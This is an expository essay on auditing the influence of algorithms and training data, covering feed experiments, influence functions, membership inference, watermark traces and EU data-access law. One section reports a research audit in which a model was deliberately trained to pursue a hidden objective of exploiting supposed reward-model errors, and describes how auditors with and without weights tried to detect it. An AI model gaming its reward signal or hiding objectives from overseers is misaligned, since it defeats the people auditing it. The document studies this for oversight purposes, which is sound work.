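A large sample doesn't help if the system under audit changes halfway through. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that a real-world experiment on a platform usually requires the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Tucker took part in one exception, a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

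In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues assigned some consenting users to a feed with the newest posts first and kept others on the usual algorithm. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. The share of untrustworthy content on Facebook was 40.9 per cent lower with the algorithm. Many readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

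The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Facebook's owner, Meta, made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed algorithm during this time to limit the spread of voter fraud claims. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first group with users of an algorithm that Facebook didn't normally use.

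Bagchi and colleagues had a separate dataset from Meta on views of news links. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy sources was around 24 per cent lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year around the experiment. That period covered 51 of the study's 91 days. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop and views were spread evenly, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, rather than 41 per cent less.

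That figure is only an illustration, because the two studies measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users with repeated reports of misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites rated poorly for accuracy. Bagchi and colleagues had no control group to compare the drop against. They acknowledge that the dates don't align perfectly and that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

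The public still can't check which version of the algorithm the study tested each week. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked memo that covers 12 of the 63 measures. Jackson helped write the memo for a committee of the US House of Representatives. One measure reduced the reach of posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Facebook withdrew it in early December and brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Another, aimed at keywords about voter fraud, ended on 30 November. Users who kept the "usual" algorithm therefore had several different versions of it within three months.

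Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their conclusions stood. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they agreed that readers shouldn't apply the results to algorithms from other periods, and noted they had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

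The defence is valid but limited. Both groups lived through the same weeks, so the random assignment still gives a fair comparison of the two feeds during that period. But the result was wrongly treated as a finding about Facebook's algorithm in general. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but nothing required Meta to register changes to the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company which knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to improve its image. They don't claim that Meta did so, and Meta had an obvious other reason for acting in November 2020. An auditor can guard against both possibilities by requiring a dated record of every change and analysing the periods before and after each large change separately.

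Even a stable algorithm would have left another gap, because switching an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The chronological feed uses the recorded list of accounts a person follows, so the group without the algorithm was still receiving some of its influence. A test that only switches an algorithm off can therefore badly underestimate A₁ − A₀.

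### Retraining a model without the suspected data

For a language model, the closest thing to A₀ is a second model trained without the suspected data. Chance differences between training runs complicate the comparison. If a measured behaviour has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across identical runs, detecting a 2-point effect takes about six runs with the data and six without, and detecting a 1-point effect takes 17 of each. Given what a single run cost Tice and colleagues, most auditors can't afford even one pair. Retraining only the fine-tuning stage costs less but misses anything the model learned earlier. Removal may also miss rewritten copies of the suspected text, or output from other models that trained on it, which leaves part of the influence in the retrained model.

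Data attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. The best known use influence functions, an idea from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. If a model with weights θ was trained on n examples, removing example z changes the weights by approximately

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

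Here ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the slope of the loss on z, which measures how strongly z pulls on the weights. H describes how sharply the average loss curves, and so how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. Multiplying the result by a behaviour's sensitivity to the weights gives the predicted change in that behaviour.

The formula is easy to check on a model that only learns the average of 100 numbers. Suppose people supplied 80 of them, with an average of 5, and an earlier model supplied the other 20, all equal to 30. The overall average is 10. With a loss of ½(θ − z)², H is 1, and the formula predicts that removing one of the model's numbers will change the average by (10 − 30)/100 = −0.2. The true change is −0.202. But adding up the predictions for all 20 gives −4, while the true change from removing them all is −5. The formula underestimates the group's effect, which matters because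 audits of AI-written data nearly always concern a group.

The error can be far worse when examples duplicate one another. Suppose a model learns an unwanted behaviour from 1,000 documents in its training set, when 250 would be enough. Removing all 1,000 would eliminate the behaviour, but removing any one would make almost no difference, so a perfectly accurate score for each document could be close to zero.

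H is also much too big to compute for large models. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used an approximation to apply the method to models of up to that size. The examples it found for larger models tended to share an idea with the model's answer, whereas those for smaller models often shared only words. But *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) showed that for neural networks, the estimates often poorly match the effect of actual retraining. They are closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the trained model while keeping it near its current weights.

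Another approach is to estimate the link between data and behaviour from many real training runs. *Datamodels* (Ilyas et al., 2022) trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset, then fitted an equation that predicts a classifier's output from the examples in its subset. This comes much closer to answering the counterfactual question, but it is impractical for a large language model. An auditor can use attribution scores to decide which data to investigate first, then retrain without the highest-scoring data to test its effect. The scores alone don't establish that removing the data would have changed the later action.

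### Testing whether a text was in the training set

All these methods require access to the training data. An outsider who has only the finished model may first want to know whether that data included particular outputs. A membership inference test relies on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text that wasn't in the training data.

These tests work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that, in most cases, several of them did barely better than guessing on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. Such models are trained on each text only about once, among an enormous number of others, so any one text leaves little trace. Many texts outside the training set also share passages with texts inside it, which blurs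 the distinction between the two.

Some earlier tests for whether a model was trained on an article turned out to depend on the articles' dates. Researchers had compared old articles the model was trained on with newer ones it wasn't, so a test could separate the two groups by whether they covered recent topics. An auditor who relied on such a test could accuse a developer of using any old article, even one it never collected.

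Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger test, which compares the target model with many similar models trained with and without each text. For models of up to 1 billion parameters under realistic conditions, the test still scored a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one less than 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the test isn't accurate enough to support an accusation about a single article.

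Text planted in advance gives much better evidence that a model was trained on it than ordinary tests do. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary tests have an unknown rate of false accusations, because the auditor doesn't have a copy of the model that never saw the text. It recommends choosing the planted text at random. For example, a publisher could generate 1,000 random sentences, put one on its website and keep the other 999 secret. A later model that was never exposed to the published sentence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it as the most predictable of the set. A developer could plant such sentences in its own model's answers to see where they end up. But a data filter may remove odd sentences, so a negative result doesn't rule out that the developer of the later model used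 the rest of the page.

### Traces of a watermark in a student model

A text watermark can plant a signal in everything a model writes. A student model trained on that text learns a weaker version of the watermark's preference for certain words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) detected this preference in a fine-tuned student when as little as 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. When they had access to the student's weights, the probability of such a strong signal arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

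The method works because an auditor can add up weak evidence over a large amount of text. Suppose chance alone would produce favoured words 50 per cent of the time, and the student picks them 50.5 per cent of the time. The difference would be undetectable in 1,000 words, but an auditor who checks about 185,000 independent word choices could expect the signal to reach the same 1 in 100,000 level.

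The EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content should make watermarks more common, but it doesn't give outside auditors the secret keys needed for this test. The developer of a student model can also remove the trace. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed it by rewriting the training text, or by cancelling out the preference whenever the student generates text.

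Like membership tests, watermark traces show only that a route for influence exists. A student model may carry a clear trace of its teacher's watermark and still make every later decision as it would have without the teacher. The auditor still needs a comparison model trained without the teacher's outputs to measure the effect.

### An audit of a model with a planted objective

Researchers can test auditors by deliberately planting a habit in a model, because they then know what the auditors should find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on synthetic documents, written by another model, which described errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further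 training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these supposed errors, and it then began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. One model's text had helped give another model the general objective of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and examined the model's internal values with sparse autoencoders, which break those values down into more interpretable features. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, as a customer would, and didn't find the objective.

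The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to show how much, and the fourth team may have been less lucky or chosen worse prompts. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show which of the two an auditor needs more.

The task was also easier than most real audits. The teams knew there was something to look for, and the documents stated the idea behind the objective so plainly that someone searching the data for "reward model" could find them. A preference passed on through lists of numbers would leave nothing comparable to search for. Even so, the team with a customer's access failed, and most outsiders have only that level of access to commercial models.

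### What the AI Act requires

Whether auditors get more than that depends largely on the law. In the EU's AI Act, Article 15(4), on high-risk systems that keep learning after release, deals most directly with feedback loops. A 2026 amendment postponed this and the other high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

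Even then, outsiders will see little of the evidence. Developers of credit scoring and hiring systems may assess their own compliance. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its developer planned and documented in the first one, so a loop can continue for years under an assessment made before it began. The Act also requires developers to keep a system's automatic logs for only six months, unless another law sets a different period. In the earlier example, a loan approved in January affects retraining only in March of the next year. A developer that kept the loan's log for only the minimum period would have deleted it eight months before the retraining.

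### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is already in force and gives outsiders more access. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026) sets out their duties in *Digital Services Act*. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health, from the design or use of their services, including their algorithms. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, and Article 40 gives researchers access to data. Breaches can cost a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the search engines covered by these rules.

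These rules could cover a ranking loop on a large platform if it created a systemic risk. They wouldn't cover the hypothetical lender, or an advertising program at a company that doesn't run a large platform, even if the program read a platform's scores.

Like the Facebook study, the yearly audits have had trouble determining whether a platform changed its system during the period they covered. Stravato Emes (2026) reports in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that TikTok's auditors couldn't verify whether the company had done so. An auditor who doesn't know which version of the system produced which data can't compare the versions. Enforcement takes one to three years, so the system may be very different by the time a case ends.

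The data available to researchers also have large gaps. According to studies that Stravato Emes cites, the platforms' research interfaces leave out about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of posts become inaccessible within weeks, and Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their copies of posts that the platforms later remove. Missing posts are a particular problem for studies of feedback loops, because a model may have learned from a post months before a researcher tries to find it.

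### How requests for data have gone

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the two kinds of access that Article 40 offers. Article 40(12) covers publicly visible data, and researchers apply to the platform for it. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, and national regulators decide on the applications. An audit of indirect influence will mostly need non-public data, because platforms don't publish their training dates, the positions in which they showed each item or the results of their A/B tests.

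Even public data have been difficult to get. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the organisation Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections. The court confirmed that researchers have a right to such data under Article 40(12) and can sue in the country where they are based. An earlier case had failed because the organisation waited too long to sue.

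The Commission accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access to data on 15 July 2026. X promised free access to its data interface, faster decisions, and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. Samuel (2026) notes in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the published summary doesn't explain how the new vetting will work, so researchers can judge it only by applying. Other platforms have been more open. Bruns reports that TikTok approved about three-quarters of applications and X rejected about the same proportion.

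Access to non-public data began only in October 2025 and has gone worse. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, an account of the process by the law firm Matheson, a regulator first checks the application. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, then assesses it in full and may order the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the order, which may lead to mediation. The regulator can later withdraw access.

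*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the first possible day. The Irish regulator rejected it on 19 February 2026 because it failed on five of seven points. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this kind of access, so inexperience doesn't explain the rejection.

The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, who said that no regulator had approved any by mid-September. Some applications were still under review after several rounds of questions, and the process was less than a year old, which may partly explain the lack of approvals.

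Applicants also have to describe the data they want without knowing what the platform holds. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described those published so far as very superficial. A researcher who wants to know when a platform retrained its recommender, and on which clicks, has to guess that a record exists and then convince a regulator that it is needed to study a systemic risk.
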